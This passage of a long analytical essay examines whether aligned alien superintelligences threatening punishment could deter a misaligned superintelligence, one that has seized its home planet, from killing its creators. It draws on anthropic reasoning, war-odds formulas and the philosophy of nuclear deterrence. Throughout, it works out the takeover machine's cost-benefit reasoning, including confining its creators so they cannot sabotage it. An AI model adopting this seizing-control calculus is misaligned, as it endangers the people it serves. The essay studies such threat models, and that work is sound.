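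The date-based estimate relies on an anthropic assumption, which is an assumption about what observers should infer from their existence and its timing. Hanson and colleagues treat humanity as a possible grabby civilisation and assume that it is equally likely to have any place in the order in which such civilisations arise. Other anthropic assumptions give very different estimates.

Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, compares several assumptions about how observers should reason from their own existence. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), observers should reason as if they had been picked at random from all possible observers, which favours hypotheses on which more observers are in their position. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), they should reason as if they had been picked at random from the observers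 who actually exist in some reference class, which favours hypotheses on which their position is typical. Cook finds it almost certain under SIA that humanity's future contains many grabby civilisations, but is about 85 per cent confident under SSA that it contains none.

Hanson and colleagues implicitly use SSA, so this second result contradicts theirs. Cook suspects that they switch reference classes. They estimate the number of hard steps by, in effect, comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, but they call humanity early by comparing it with all advanced life, including life on much longer-lived planets. Cook argues that anyone who used the wider comparison throughout would believe in many hard steps or in long-lived habitable planets, but not both, and humanity looks very early only if both exist. The disagreement therefore partly depends on whether planets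 around small red stars can support advanced life. If they certainly can, SSA also favours grabby neighbours.

Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, shows why SIA has a strong effect. Suppose that, in an observable universe of about 10²² stars, civilisations arise once per 10²⁰ stars on one hypothesis and once per 10³⁰ on another. The first predicts ten billion times as many civilisations like ours, so SIA favours it by that factor. Much higher densities are unlikely because aliens would already have reached Earth, so the estimate is close to the highest density that the empty sky allows. At that density, probes leaving Earth at 80 per cent of the speed of light would find, on average, 95 per cent of the space they can reach already occupied. Finnveden has little confidence in the exact density but is more confident that, without an Earth-born civilisation,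 aliens would on average occupy between 30 and 95 per cent of space.

A machine might reject SIA and still act as if it had neighbours. Finnveden and Cook both find that non-causal decision theories lead to much the same behaviour as SIA if an agent's goals add up value across all places, as they do for a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are. If civilisations are common, the same decision occurs on more planets, so more value depends on it.

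The case for a low estimate doesn't depend on SSA. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Anders Sandberg summarises work with Toby Ord and Eric Drexler that combines the scientific uncertainties about how life arises, without giving extra weight to hypotheses with more observers. They find a large probability that there is little or no alien life. A superintelligence would presumably know more than they do about planets and the origin of life, but it could not work out from more data which anthropic theory to use.

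### Who can still meet

Even if other civilisations exist, many are out of reach because the space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate. According to *A Map of the Universe*, no rocket or light signal leaving Earth now can ever reach a galaxy with a redshift (the stretching of its light by cosmic expansion) above 1.69, even though telescopes can see many such galaxies.

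The later a civilisation starts expanding, the less space it can reach. Finnveden calculates that one that started five billion years ago could have reached 2.7 times as much space as one starting now, while one that starts ten billion years from now could reach only 15 per cent as much. In about 100 billion years, travellers will be unable to leave their own group of galaxies. The Milky Way's group contains a little over fifty galaxies.

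Two civilisations can meet halfway even if neither could ever reach the other's home. A punisher might therefore defeat a machine at the border and still never reach the galaxies on the far side of its territory. The threat would then be smaller, because the machine would risk only part of what it owns.

### Age and strength

In *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, MSRayne offers a simple rule for who would win. A superintelligence that expands in all directions at a constant speed controls a sphere whose radius grows with its age, so its resources grow with the cube of its age. If the chance of winning a war is proportional to resources, a machine of age t fights a punisher of age u at odds of t³ to u³. The punisher's chance of prevailing is

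w = u³ / (t³ + u³).

In the earlier example, a machine seizes its planet in year 0, and a punisher is built 100 million years later and 150 million light years away. They meet when the machine is about 133 million years old and the punisher 33 million. The machine is then four times as old and has 64 times the resources, so the punisher has a 1/65 chance of winning, or 1.5 per cent.

Under the cube rule, only the ratio of the ages matters, so a lead of a few days is negligible by the time two civilisations meet after a hundred million years. In *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, however, 9-tsiak believes that a rival a few days older would have an invincible advantage. Jules, a reader of the story, argued that a superintelligence's position relative to resources and rivals should matter more than when it was created, because its phase of explosive self-improvement is short compared with the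 time it needs to spread across the stars.

The speed of light also limits how much older the machine can be than the punisher when they meet. Suppose both expand at a fraction β of the speed of light, and the punisher comes into existence before light from the machine's takeover reaches it. If we ignore cosmic expansion, the machine can then be at most (1 + β)/(1 − β) times as old as the punisher, however far apart they started. At half the speed of light, the limit is 3, so the punisher's chance is at least 1 in 28. At nine-tenths, the limit is 19, and the chance can be as low as 1 in 6,860.

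By the same calculation, MSRayne's plan to broadcast a message has a weakness. Civilisations that build a punisher only after hearing from Earth will be close to the limit or beyond it, because the signal reaches them not long before the ships do. MSRayne accepts that the odds would then greatly favour Earth's machine, but still expects it to give up something. Punishers that arose independently, especially older ones, would be much more dangerous to Earth's machine.

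The cube rule assumes that both sides expand equally fast. A side that expands 10 per cent faster over the same period has 33 per cent more resources. The rule also assumes that both have had free space around them. In simulations by Hanson and colleagues, the earliest civilisations tend to get the largest territories, and later ones often arise in the gaps and stay small. Cosmic expansion also handicaps late starters, because each year of travel takes them past fewer galaxies than it would have earlier.

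MSRayne admits not knowing whether the chance of victory is proportional to resources. If the odds depended on the square of the resources, a machine three times as old would win 729 times out of 730. But an empire hundreds of millions of light years across cannot quickly concentrate all its strength at one border, so the two sides might be fairly evenly matched where they meet, whatever their total size.

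### If attack or defence is easier

The rule also treats attackers and defenders alike, but a punisher has to attack a machine in territory that the machine has had time to fortify. If resources count ten times as much in defence, the punisher's chance of winning falls from 1/28 to 1/271 against a machine three times its age, and from 1/2 to 1/11 against one of the same age. The machine would probably also lose less in a defeat, since the punisher might take only a few outer galaxies.

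If attack is easier than defence, a small punisher can be a serious threat. Luke Perrin, another reader of *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, imagined a weaker AI that could ruin 99 per cent of a stronger one's star systems. He expected the two to divide everything equally, because each could destroy both. He thought that if the weaker AI could destroy only its own systems, the stronger one could probably extort resources from it. If neither could destroy anything quickly, the weaker AI could only use what it had until the other arrived. Another commenter, moridinamael, thought attack would probably always be easier, because even humans can build hydrogen bombs that travel between continents. These are readers' conjectures, and nobody knows what weapons such civilisations would have.

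The most extreme weapon in this literature is false vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a different physical state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Cook mentions that a civilisation might trigger it deliberately as a scorched-earth policy. Even a small punisher could use this weapon, but doing so would also destroy the punisher and everyone it was trying to protect.

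### The condition for compliance

The machine can compare killing its creators with sparing them. Let 1 be the value it expects if it kills them and nobody ever punishes it. Sparing them reduces that value by a fraction c. Let q be the chance that the machine meets a punisher, w the chance that the punisher prevails if it attacks, and L the fraction of value that the machine loses if the punisher prevails.

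A punisher may not attack every machine that killed its creators, and it may attack some that didn't. Call the probability of an attack after betrayal a, and after compliance b. The expected loss from betrayal is q × w × a × L. The expected loss from compliance is c + q × w × b × L. Compliance is therefore better if

c < q × w × s × L,

where s = a − b, the amount by which betrayal makes punishment likelier. (The formula ignores the small saving from having slightly less to lose after paying c.)

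MSRayne's condition is that the machine must lose less by complying than it would by being punished. The formula brings probabilities into this condition and multiplies them, so one small factor is enough to make the whole threat small. If a punisher attacks every misaligned machine regardless of how the machine treated its creators, s is zero and the punisher deters nothing, however strong it is.

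As an example, suppose that q is 0.1, s is 0.5 and a defeated machine loses everything, so L is 1. The most that compliance can cost before it stops being worthwhile then depends on the two ages:

| Machine's age compared with the punisher's | Punisher's chance w | Highest worthwhile cost c |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 27/28 | 4.8% |
| Equal | 1/2 | 2.5% |
| Twice | 1/9 | 0.56% |
| Three times | 1/28 | 0.18% |
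| Nineteen times | 1/6,860 | 0.0007% |

These inputs illustrate the formula and are not estimates. The limits could be considerably higher, because the formula counts only the cases in which the machine is defeated, and war is destructive even for the winner. If the machine also loses a tenth of its value whenever it wins, the limit for a machine three times as old rises from 0.18 to 0.66 per cent. Punishers that are almost certain to lose can therefore still deter the machine if they do enough damage first.

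The limits also fall because a machine with neighbours gets less of the universe than one without, so a given share of its resources makes fewer paperclips. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it has neighbours, including a punisher, and that they leave it only a twentieth of the space it would otherwise fill. The cases with neighbours then account for about 0.55 per cent of the paperclips it can expect to make. If compliance takes the same share of resources in every case, q should be 0.0055 instead of 0.1, and the limit for a machine three times as old drops to about 0.01 per cent.

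Cook finds a related effect in a toy model of war, in which each civilisation's chance of winning is proportional to its volume and the winner takes everything. War wastes resources, so the prospect of it reduces what an agent can achieve in a universe with neighbours. If war is likely enough, an agent that values resources in proportion to their amount should make most of its plans as if it were alone.

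### One star or a tenth of everything

Merely sparing the creators requires the machine to give up very little by this standard. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars. Ships travelling at 80 per cent of the speed of light would reach about half as many. If other civilisations took 95 per cent of those, about 5 × 10¹⁹ would remain, and leaving one star to the creators would mean giving up a share of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Even the lowest limit in the table is more than a hundred trillion times as high.

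The comparison of stars leaves out the effect of delay. When it takes over, the machine has only one planetary system, and leaving part of it to the creators may delay its first ships while distant galaxies move out of reach. Cook calculates that for ships travelling at half the speed of light, a delay of 100 years loses about 0.0000019 per cent of the volume a civilisation could reach, and perhaps no useful volume at all, since galaxies are clumped together. That is far more than one star, but only about a hundred-thousandth of the 0.18 per cent limit. At the same rate, the machine could wait some nine million years before reaching that limit.

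The danger from the creators may matter more. A civilisation that has built one superintelligence might build another, or sabotage the first. If letting them live carries even a 0.2 per cent chance of ruining the machine's plans, this alone exceeds the 0.18 per cent limit. The machine could reduce the risk by keeping them under guard or preventing them from building computers. So even if it could spare them at little loss to itself, they might not be free, and a punisher might not accept the arrangement.

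In the example, giving the creators a tenth of everything is four times the limit for a machine the same age as the punisher, and 56 times the limit for one three times as old. For a tenth to be worth giving at equal ages, with the other figures unchanged, the chance of meeting a punisher would have to exceed 40 per cent. A machine more than about 2.1 times as old as the punisher would never give up that much to avoid defeat, even if it were certain to meet a punisher that attacked all betrayers and nobody else, because its risk of losing the war would be below a tenth.

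The argument therefore gives a misaligned superintelligence a much stronger reason to leave one inhabited system alone than to share the universe. A punisher that wants more for the creators has to be more likely to appear, more powerful or more destructive.

### Diminishing returns

We have assumed so far that each extra galaxy is worth as much to the machine as the last. If each is worth less than the last, the machine values safety more, as aphyer's comment on Alexander's story implied. Suppose the value it gets from its resources grows with their square root. Giving up 1 per cent of them then lowers that value by only about 0.5 per cent, so the machine can give up about twice as much for the same loss.

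The effect is far stronger if value grows with the logarithm of the number of stars, so that each doubling adds the same amount. Count a single star as zero and 2 × 10²¹ stars as 1. Ceding a tenth of all those stars then costs only 0.2 per cent of the total value. With the same probabilities as before, the largest share of resources that the machine should give up is as follows:

| How value grows with resources | Machine three times as old | Equal ages |
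|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.18% | 2.5% |
| With the square root | 0.36% | 4.9% |
| With the logarithm | 8.4% | 71% |

But these figures assume a total defeat. A machine whose utility is logarithmic in the number of stars it holds would lose only 1.4 per cent of that utility if it lost half of them, so the threat of a limited war would hardly deter it. Diminishing returns make a machine easy to deter only if the punisher can destroy almost everything it has.

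There is no particular reason to expect a misaligned machine to have such goals. The standard paperclip maximiser values every paperclip equally and is the hardest of the three to persuade.

### Time

A distant war is a weaker deterrent to a machine that cares less about the distant future. Economists often describe such preferences with exponential discounting, under which the weight of an outcome shrinks by a fixed percentage every year. At 1 per cent a year, an outcome loses half its weight in about 70 years, and after 200 million years its weight is too small to influence any decision. A meeting a billion years away keeps at least a third of its weight only if the rate is no higher than about one ten-millionth of a per cent a year.

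Discounting also means that the machine gives up more of what it values by sparing its creators. If it discounts at 1 per cent a year, and the value it produces each year grows with the cube of its age, almost all the value it cares about comes in the first thousand years. It holds only its home system at the start of that period, and only a small part of one galaxy by the end. The creators' planet is then a much larger share of what matters to it than one star in 10²¹.

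MSRayne therefore suggests that builders try to give their superintelligence the lowest discount rate they can. This would help only if they could control the machine's patience but not its other goals. A patient machine would also have more reason to seize distant galaxies.

Some goals limit the harm a late punishment can do, even if the machine doesn't discount the future. A machine that only wants to have made as many paperclips as possible would lose only its future production, so its L may be well below 1. If it instead wants as many paperclips as possible to exist at the end of the universe, the punisher can melt them all down. Murphy, a reader of *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, pointed out that some goals are best served by the machine destroying a large region of nearby galaxies along with itself. A threat to destroy such a machine would have little effect.

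### Goals with no negative range

A paperclip maximiser can't score below zero, so L can never exceed 1. Even if every war left it with nothing, win or lose, it should never give up a larger share of its value than the chance that a punisher attacks it, which puts a firm limit on what a punisher can demand.

If a machine's goals make some outcomes worse than total defeat, a victorious punisher could fill space with what the machine hates. Suppose the machine values full success at 1, total defeat at 0 and this punishment at -9. L is then 10, and all the limits in the example rise tenfold. A machine three times as old should be willing to give up as much as 1.8 per cent, and one of equal age as much as 25 per cent, so ceding a tenth of everything would be worthwhile in the second case.

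Whether any civilisation should make such threats is a separate matter, as is whether a machine would respond to them or refuse on principle.

### Very small probabilities

Giving up one star is such a small loss that almost any chance of punishment seems enough to make the machine comply. If the machine gives up a share of 2 × 10⁻²⁰, and we again assume that it is three times as old as the punisher and that s is 0.5, compliance is worthwhile when the chance of meeting a punisher is higher than about one in a billion billion. Even someone who thinks humanity is probably alone in the universe would be unlikely to claim that much certainty.

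Some agents may ignore risks below a certain probability. A machine that disregarded anything less likely than one in a million would not be deterred by a one-in-a-billion chance of punishment, even though compliance comes out ahead under the formula. Such a cut-off would matter only if punishers were extremely improbable, and would make no difference if the chance of meeting one were a few per cent.

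A more serious difficulty is that the opposite possibilities are no longer negligible. Some distant civilisation might regard mercy as weakness and attack machines that show it, or the creators might one day help an invader. Each possibility has some small probability that the machine has to subtract. If punishment for betrayal and punishment for mercy are about equally likely, s is close to zero, and it can even be negative. These exceptions make little difference when the chance of meeting a punisher is substantial, but if the whole case for compliance depends on a chance of one in a billion billion, the machine has to know that the remaining possibilities favour mercy, and it has very little evidence about them.

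### Changing its own goals

The machine could also comply in the way MSRayne prefers, by rewriting its own goals. This change would be bad by its present goals to the extent that it led to fewer paperclips.

Suppose sparing the creators costs c₁ and makes punishment less likely by s₁, while changing goals costs c₂ and makes it less likely by s₂. Changing goals is the better of the two if

c₂ − c₁ < q × w × (s₂ − s₁) × L.

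If punishers are satisfied as long as the creators are alive, s₁ and s₂ are equal and the machine has no reason to make the further sacrifice of changing its goals. If sparing the creators lowers the share of machines that punishers attack by 30 percentage points, and doing both lowers it by 80, the difference between s₁ and s₂ is 0.5. With q at 0.1, L at 1 and equal ages, changing goals is then worth up to an additional 2.5 per cent.

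MSRayne's rule, read literally, makes s₁ zero, because it doesn't mention whether the creators are alive. But a rule that accepts only full alignment cannot deter a paperclip maximiser. If its creators have no use for paperclips, becoming fully aligned means giving up practically everything the machine values, and it can't lose more than that by being defeated. Since defeat is also uncertain, it would rather risk defeat than become aligned. The threat can work on such a machine only if punishers accept partial alignment or merely sparing the creators.

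Partial alignment is harder to define than it sounds. Suppose a machine adopts a new goal that gives a weight of 0.9 to paperclips and 0.1 to its creators' values, and that the payoff from each grows in proportion to the resources spent on it. The machine will still make only paperclips, since each unit of resources adds more to its total payoff when spent on them. If the weight on its creators' values rose above one half, it would spend everything on those values instead.

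The result is more moderate if the creators' values have diminishing returns, which might be the case if the first few planets mattered more to them than the billionth galaxy. If their good grows with the square root of their resources, a weight of 0.1 leads the machine to give them about 0.3 per cent of everything. In the original example, that concession is worth making for a machine of the same age as the punisher but not for one three times as old. A punisher that inspected the machine's goals and found a weight of 10 per cent might expect the creators to have received far more than 0.3 per cent.

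The advantage of the machine changing its own goals, rather than simply leaving its creators alone, is that the change lasts. The machine must keep its creators safe for perhaps a billion years, across colonies that take millions of years to exchange messages. If every colony has the new goals, each will protect the creators without instructions. A punisher may also trust such a machine more than one that is merely waiting for the danger to pass.

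The permanence of a goal change is also a drawback, because in the example there is a 90 per cent chance that no punisher ever appears. A machine that has only spared its creators can reconsider as it learns more about its neighbours, while one that has rewritten its goals will no longer want to. A misaligned superintelligence would therefore prefer to spare its creators first and change its goals only if a punisher appeared, unless punishers treated such late compliance as betrayal.

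## Why the punisher would carry out the threat

When a punisher meets a machine that killed its creators, a war would use up the punisher's resources, might destroy the punisher, and would not bring the creators back.

Suppose the punisher values a peaceful border at 10 and a war, after accounting for losses and the risk of defeat, at 6. These values are the same whether or not the machine killed its creators, so a punisher that considers only the future would make peace either way. If it valued the war at 12, because it wanted the machine's galaxies, it would attack either way. Killing its creators therefore doesn't change the machine's chance of being attacked, and a machine that foresees this has no reason to comply with the threat.

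A forward-looking punisher might even make it safer for a machine to betray its creators by killing them all. If the punisher cares about other species, it has more to gain by invading a machine that holds its creators captive, because victory would free them, than by invading one whose creators are dead.

Strategists and philosophers worked on much the same problem in nuclear deterrence during the Cold War.

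### Whether to carry out a threat that has failed

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling observes that it may matter little how much carrying out a threat would hurt the person who makes it, provided the other side believes the threat. For example, people cross busy streets against the traffic lights, although a collision would hurt them far more than the driver. A country that wants others to believe it would fight abroad at great risk needs both an army and the intention to fight, which it may have to acquire deliberately, and it must communicate that intention persuasively. A general can do this by burning the bridges behind his army, so that if the enemy attacks anyway, he fights because he can't retreat.

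Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, asks whether a good person could follow this kind of advice. He considers a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies would discover a bluff. The intention would very probably prevent the attack, and the harm it threatens is not much greater than the harm it prevents. But retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, so if the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

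Kavka concludes that the nation would be right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out. People usually judge an intention by the act it aims at, since most intentions have few other important effects. A deterrent intention also influences the opponent, and if it succeeds, the act never happens. Kavka argues that when the stakes are this high, this influence determines whether forming the intention is right.

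Kavka argues that a rational and morally good agent can't form the intention to retaliate. Someone who knows he will have conclusive reasons not to retaliate can pledge to do so, but he is only trying to intend it. To succeed, he would have to become a worse person, for instance one who cares more about retribution than about innocent lives. Kavka accepts that it could be right to corrupt oneself in this way, and wrong for a partly corrupt agent to reform. The defender could also give control of the sanction to someone known to be vengeful, or to a machine programmed to retaliate automatically.

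Other philosophers disagreed about whether retaliation is moral. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes a more direct objection to nuclear deterrence, that retaliation serves no useful purpose because it comes only after deterrence has failed, and that no truly moral agent could be ready to inflict such harm without one. But Finkelstein (1999) argues in *Threats and Preemptive Practices* that the failure of a threat can sometimes make it permissible to inflict a harm that would have been wrong before.

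A punisher's position only partly resembles that of Kavka's nation. War on a paperclip maximiser need not kill anyone innocent, although it would use up resources that could support a great many lives. The nation can also expect its threat to work, whereas a punisher whose policy sways only one misaligned machine in ten will meet many it failed to sway, and will have to fight them or break its commitment.

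### The toxin puzzle and Gauthier's answer

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) removes the moral issue and the opponent. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight tonight, intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives hours before the time for drinking, and the recipient can keep it without drinking (original terms quoted in Somers, *Kavka's toxin puzzle*, 2010). By the afternoon, drinking would bring only illness. Kavka thought drinking could not be rational, which makes it hard for a rational person to intend at midnight to drink.

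The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), he argued that if adopting an intention is rational, acting on it is rational too. On his view, an agent whose threat has failed should carry it out if she still thinks that making it was the best choice given what she knew at the time.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, applies this kind of reasoning to the toxin puzzle. To earn the million, a sensible person would let someone tie her to a couch overnight, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin in the morning. She could earn the same money without the night on the couch by deciding to drink the toxin and then drinking it. Gauthier therefore thinks it mad not to be the sort of person who would drink it.

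Dworkin (1985) similarly held in *Nuclear Intentions* that someone who makes a legitimate threat needs no separate justification for carrying it out. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour objected that Gauthier's calculation makes sense only if precommitments guarantee that the retaliator will act. They argued that threats that aren't credible are empty and invite attack.

David Lewis sided with Kavka. In *Devil's bargains and the real world*, Lewis (1984) argues that the two acts must be judged separately. He holds that it can be right to form the intention today and wrong to retaliate tomorrow, even though the first act may cause the second. He adds that the paradox doesn't arise if the defender has made retaliation automatic, or has staked his reputation on it so that retaliating serves a purpose.

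Ten years after his first paper on the subject, Gauthier partly retracted his view. In *Assure and Threaten*, he holds that an agent should keep a commitment only if, when the time comes, she expects to end up better off than if she had made no commitment. A farmer who promises to help with his neighbour's harvest in return for help with his own passes this test, because the neighbour has already helped him by the time he has to keep the promise. A farmer who threatens to neglect a shared lane unless her neighbour keeps helping to maintain it fails this test. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves her with a ruined lane, which is worse for her than maintaining it alone.

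Gauthier still allows threats that belong to a wider policy. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money once and still be better off than if it had never adopted the policy. He rules out "apocalyptic" threats, which would harm the threatener more if carried out than the whole policy could benefit it. By this standard, a punisher could rationally fight one betrayer if its policy had led enough other machines to spare their creators, but not start a war that would destroy the punisher itself.

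### Building the commitment into the machine

Kavka's automatic retaliator resembles the plan in *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens*, in which a civilisation writes its promise into its superintelligence. But a superintelligence may be able to rewrite itself, unlike a timer attached to a missile.

Whether the commitment survives depends on how the creators build it. Suppose the machine's only goal is the welfare of its creators' species, and the creators add a rule requiring it to punish betrayal. If following the rule would harm the species, the machine has a reason to delete the rule. If the creators instead make punishing betrayal a goal in itself, the machine has a reason to keep that goal, because deleting it would lead to less of what the machine wants.

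Lewis considers a person who implants an intention in themselves. The person would have to implant something like a desire to carry it out, so carrying it out would satisfy a desire. Lewis argues that this makes the act rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire may not cohere with everything else the person wants.

For the same reason, a desire to punish could make a superintelligence less aligned. A peaceful species that gave its machine this desire would be corrupting the machine, as Kavka's good agent corrupts himself. A vengeful species wouldn't need to add the desire, because an aligned superintelligence would already share it. Lewis doubts that a man could really love his country if he were not at all disposed to harm its enemies, and a species could feel the same kind of solidarity with murdered aliens.

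The creators would also have to define betrayal accurately enough that the definition still works hundreds of millions of years later. If it were too broad, their machine would attack some superintelligences that had complied, which would waste resources and weaken the deterrent.

A machine that has just seized its planet can only predict whether the creators of later superintelligences will have a reason to write the commitment into them, because there is no source code to inspect yet.

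### Reputation with those still to be met

Carrying out the threat can earn the punisher a reputation that benefits it later, so even an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) can have this motive. Gauthier removes the motive from his harvest story by having the farmer sell his farm and retire to Florida, where he is unlikely to meet his neighbours again. A punisher can't retire, and it may have to negotiate with other superintelligences for billions of years. They may trust its treaties more if it has kept a commitment even when doing so left it worse off.

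However, a punisher's reputation can protect creators only from machines that learn of a war before they do something irreversible, such as killing their creators. In the earlier example, the punisher and the machine meet in about year 133 million. Another machine that seizes its planet in year 250 million, 200 million light years from the battle, will not see the war until year 333 million. A war is best able to influence machines that are still keeping their creators alive and could change their minds.

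The audience also shrinks eventually, because no new machine will face the choice once grabby civilisations have filled the universe. If all the parties knew which war would be the last, the punisher would have no reputational reason to fight it. The others would expect the punisher not to fight, so fighting the previous war would not build a useful reputation either, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier war. Uncertainty about how many meetings remain can prevent this, and superintelligences spread over such distances would probably be very uncertain.

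### Parfit's hitchhiker

An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) may carry out its threat even without a special desire to do so or an audience. The standard illustration is the philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case, which Older Brother cites in *The Demiurge's Older Brother*. A stranded traveller will die in the desert unless a driver takes her to town, and he will do so only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 on arrival.

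As in the prisoner's dilemma where players move in turn, a traveller who follows CDT or evidential decision theory (EDT) would keep the money once in town, so the driver leaves her in the desert. A UDT traveller pays, because a policy of paying leaves her alive but $1,000 poorer, while a policy of refusing leads to her death. The harvest story has the same structure, with the neighbour in the driver's place.

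Paying is the better policy even if the driver predicts only slightly better than a coin toss. Suppose the traveller values her life at $1 million, and the driver predicts correctly with probability p whether her policy is to pay or to refuse. Paying is worth $999,000 × p, and refusing is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − p), so paying is better if p is above about 50.03 per cent.

The traveller pays after the driver's prediction has saved her life, whereas the punisher fights a machine that has already ignored its threat. This difference led Gauthier to treat threats and assurances separately. An updateless agent can still have a reason to fight, but the benefit has to come from cases other than the one it is in.

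### Who benefits

Some of the benefit goes to creators on other planets, whose machines foresee the policy and spare them. An aligned superintelligence has reason to want this only if its own creators' values supply one. MSRayne believes that humans care about the welfare of other species and would regard their extinction as a great loss to the universe. Humans also have a selfish reason, because a misaligned machine that controlled more of the universe than their descendants did could threaten those descendants. A species interested only in blue moss might care only about the selfish reason.

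MSRayne argues that the policy can also benefit the punisher's own kind if their AI turns out misaligned. Before a civilisation builds a superintelligence, it doesn't know whether it will be able to punish or will depend on its own AI to spare it.

### The choice before a civilisation knows its fate

Suppose a civilisation gives itself a 0.3 chance of building an aligned superintelligence and values its own survival at 1. If it commits to punishing betrayal, other civilisations do the same, and their commitments raise the probability that a misaligned machine spares its creators by 0.1. If its own superintelligence turns out aligned, the civilisation can expect to lose 0.05 by carrying out the punishments, allowing for the chance that the superintelligence never meets a betrayer.

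Committing then gains 0.7 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.07 and loses 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. The net benefit is 0.055, so the commitment is worth making.

This result assumes that all the other civilisations' commitments vary with its own. If only a tenth of them do, the gain falls to 0.007 while the loss stays at 0.015, so the commitment is no longer worthwhile. With these figures, it is worthwhile only if at least about 21 per cent of the other commitments vary with its own.

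More generally, let p be the chance of alignment, f the share of other civilisations' commitments that vary with one's own, r the rise in the chance of survival if they all commit, and k the expected cost of punishing. Committing is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × f × r > p × k.

The result depends heavily on how optimistic the civilisation is. The table keeps r at 0.1 and k at 0.05.

| Chance of alignment | Gain if all other commitments vary with one's own | Gain if a tenth do | Cost |
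|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 30% | 0.070 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.045 |

A civilisation that expects to fail at alignment has a good reason to commit to punishing even if few other civilisations' decisions are correlated with its own, but one that is 90 per cent confident of success has no reason to commit even if all of them are. This is a problem for the deterrent, because only civilisations that succeed can become punishers. Suppose ten civilisations have a 10 per cent chance of alignment, ten have a 90 per cent chance, and each commits only if it benefits. On average, ten of the twenty will build aligned superintelligences, but only one of those ten will have committed to punishing.

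Concern for other species can change the result. The earlier civilisation, with a 0.3 chance of alignment and a tenth of commitments varying with its own, might value the survival of each alien species at a hundredth of its own. If there are a hundred species whose misaligned machines might respond to the commitments, each species becomes 0.01 more likely to survive, which adds 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 to the gain. The total gain is then 0.017, slightly more than the loss.

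A civilisation that follows causal decision theory would count the gain from committing only to the extent that its commitment can cause others to commit, for instance because they hear of it, but it would count the losses in full.

### An agent that already exists

These calculations apply to a civilisation that doesn't yet know whether its superintelligence will be aligned. An aligned superintelligence that meets a betrayer already knows that its creators succeeded. They did not need anyone's mercy, so the gain of 0.07 has disappeared and only the losses from fighting remain. If they had failed, a misaligned machine would exist in its place.

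Loquat objects to the bargain in *The Demiurge's Older Brother* on the grounds that an AI that already exists need not care about cases in which it doesn't, and the same objection applies here. Loquat adds that carrying out the threat could take a lot of resources. A machine that has spent its time conquering young civilisations may have more resources than the punisher, and the punisher's creators may disapprove of the war and try to shut it down. Loquat also doubts that an AI could guarantee that its future self would risk destruction for aliens who might not exist.

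Chevron, another commenter, made a similar point by comparing the AI's position to a version of Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it foresees that the player will take that box and leave a second one, which holds a smaller sum. A player who can already see the million seems to lose nothing by taking both boxes. Chevron noted that an AI that knows it exists is in the same position as this player.

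The updateless reply starts from the fact that every potential punisher is in this position, because only aligned superintelligences can be punishers and each knows that its own creators succeeded. If this knowledge were a good enough reason not to punish, none of them would ever punish, misaligned machines would foresee this, and the species at their mercy would lose the protection. An updateless agent therefore keeps giving every case the weight it had beforehand, even those it has learned are not its own, and carries out the policy that was best across all of them.

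An example from Gauthier shows how his 1984 and 1994 views differ. A farmer gets 5 if he and his neighbour each harvest alone. If they help each other, he gets 8 with a probability of 0.8 and 0 otherwise, which is 6.4 on average, so promising to help seems worthwhile. Suppose the neighbour helps first, and the farmer then learns that returning the help will leave him with 0. On the 1984 view, he should return it anyway, because the promise was reasonable when he made it. On the 1994 view, he shouldn't, because he would have been better off never promising.

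A farmer who takes the later view can sincerely promise only that he will help if he is lucky. The neighbour gets 10 when the farmer returns the help and 0 when he doesn't, so his promise is worth 8 to her on average. She gets 9 by working alone, so she refuses, and the farmer ends up with 5 instead of an expected 6.4.

Although an aligned superintelligence is lucky by ordinary standards, it resembles the unlucky farmer because it has to bear the burden of protection that its creators turned out not to need. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, it should abandon the commitment unless the benefits to other species were large enough by its own values. UDT is consistent with his earlier view. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier concedes that no account of reasons can guarantee an agent the best expected outcome as judged from every point in time.

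A civilisation can avoid some of this dispute by acting early. If it follows EDT and gives its superintelligence a lasting desire to punish before learning whether the project has succeeded, the superintelligence will fight even if it would never have chosen the policy itself. But its creators, having survived, may then be in a war they no longer want.

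## How separate civilisations could hold to one rule

A misaligned superintelligence can't know which civilisations it will meet, so deterrence depends on how many of them commit to punishing and whether they punish the same behaviour.

### One punisher and many

The more punishers there are, the more likely the machine is to meet one and the more likely the punishment is to succeed. Under MSRayne's cube rule, a machine three times as old as a punisher has 27 times its resources and loses only one war in 28. If ten such punishers attack together, they have 10 units of resources against the machine's 27, so their chance of winning is 10/37, or 27 per cent. *Co-ordinated punishment and evolution* (2010), a blog post on evolutionary research, illustrates this with a crime. Someone who goes after the criminals alone will probably die and achieve nothing, but a sheriff's posse spreads the risk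 over many people and is more likely to succeed.

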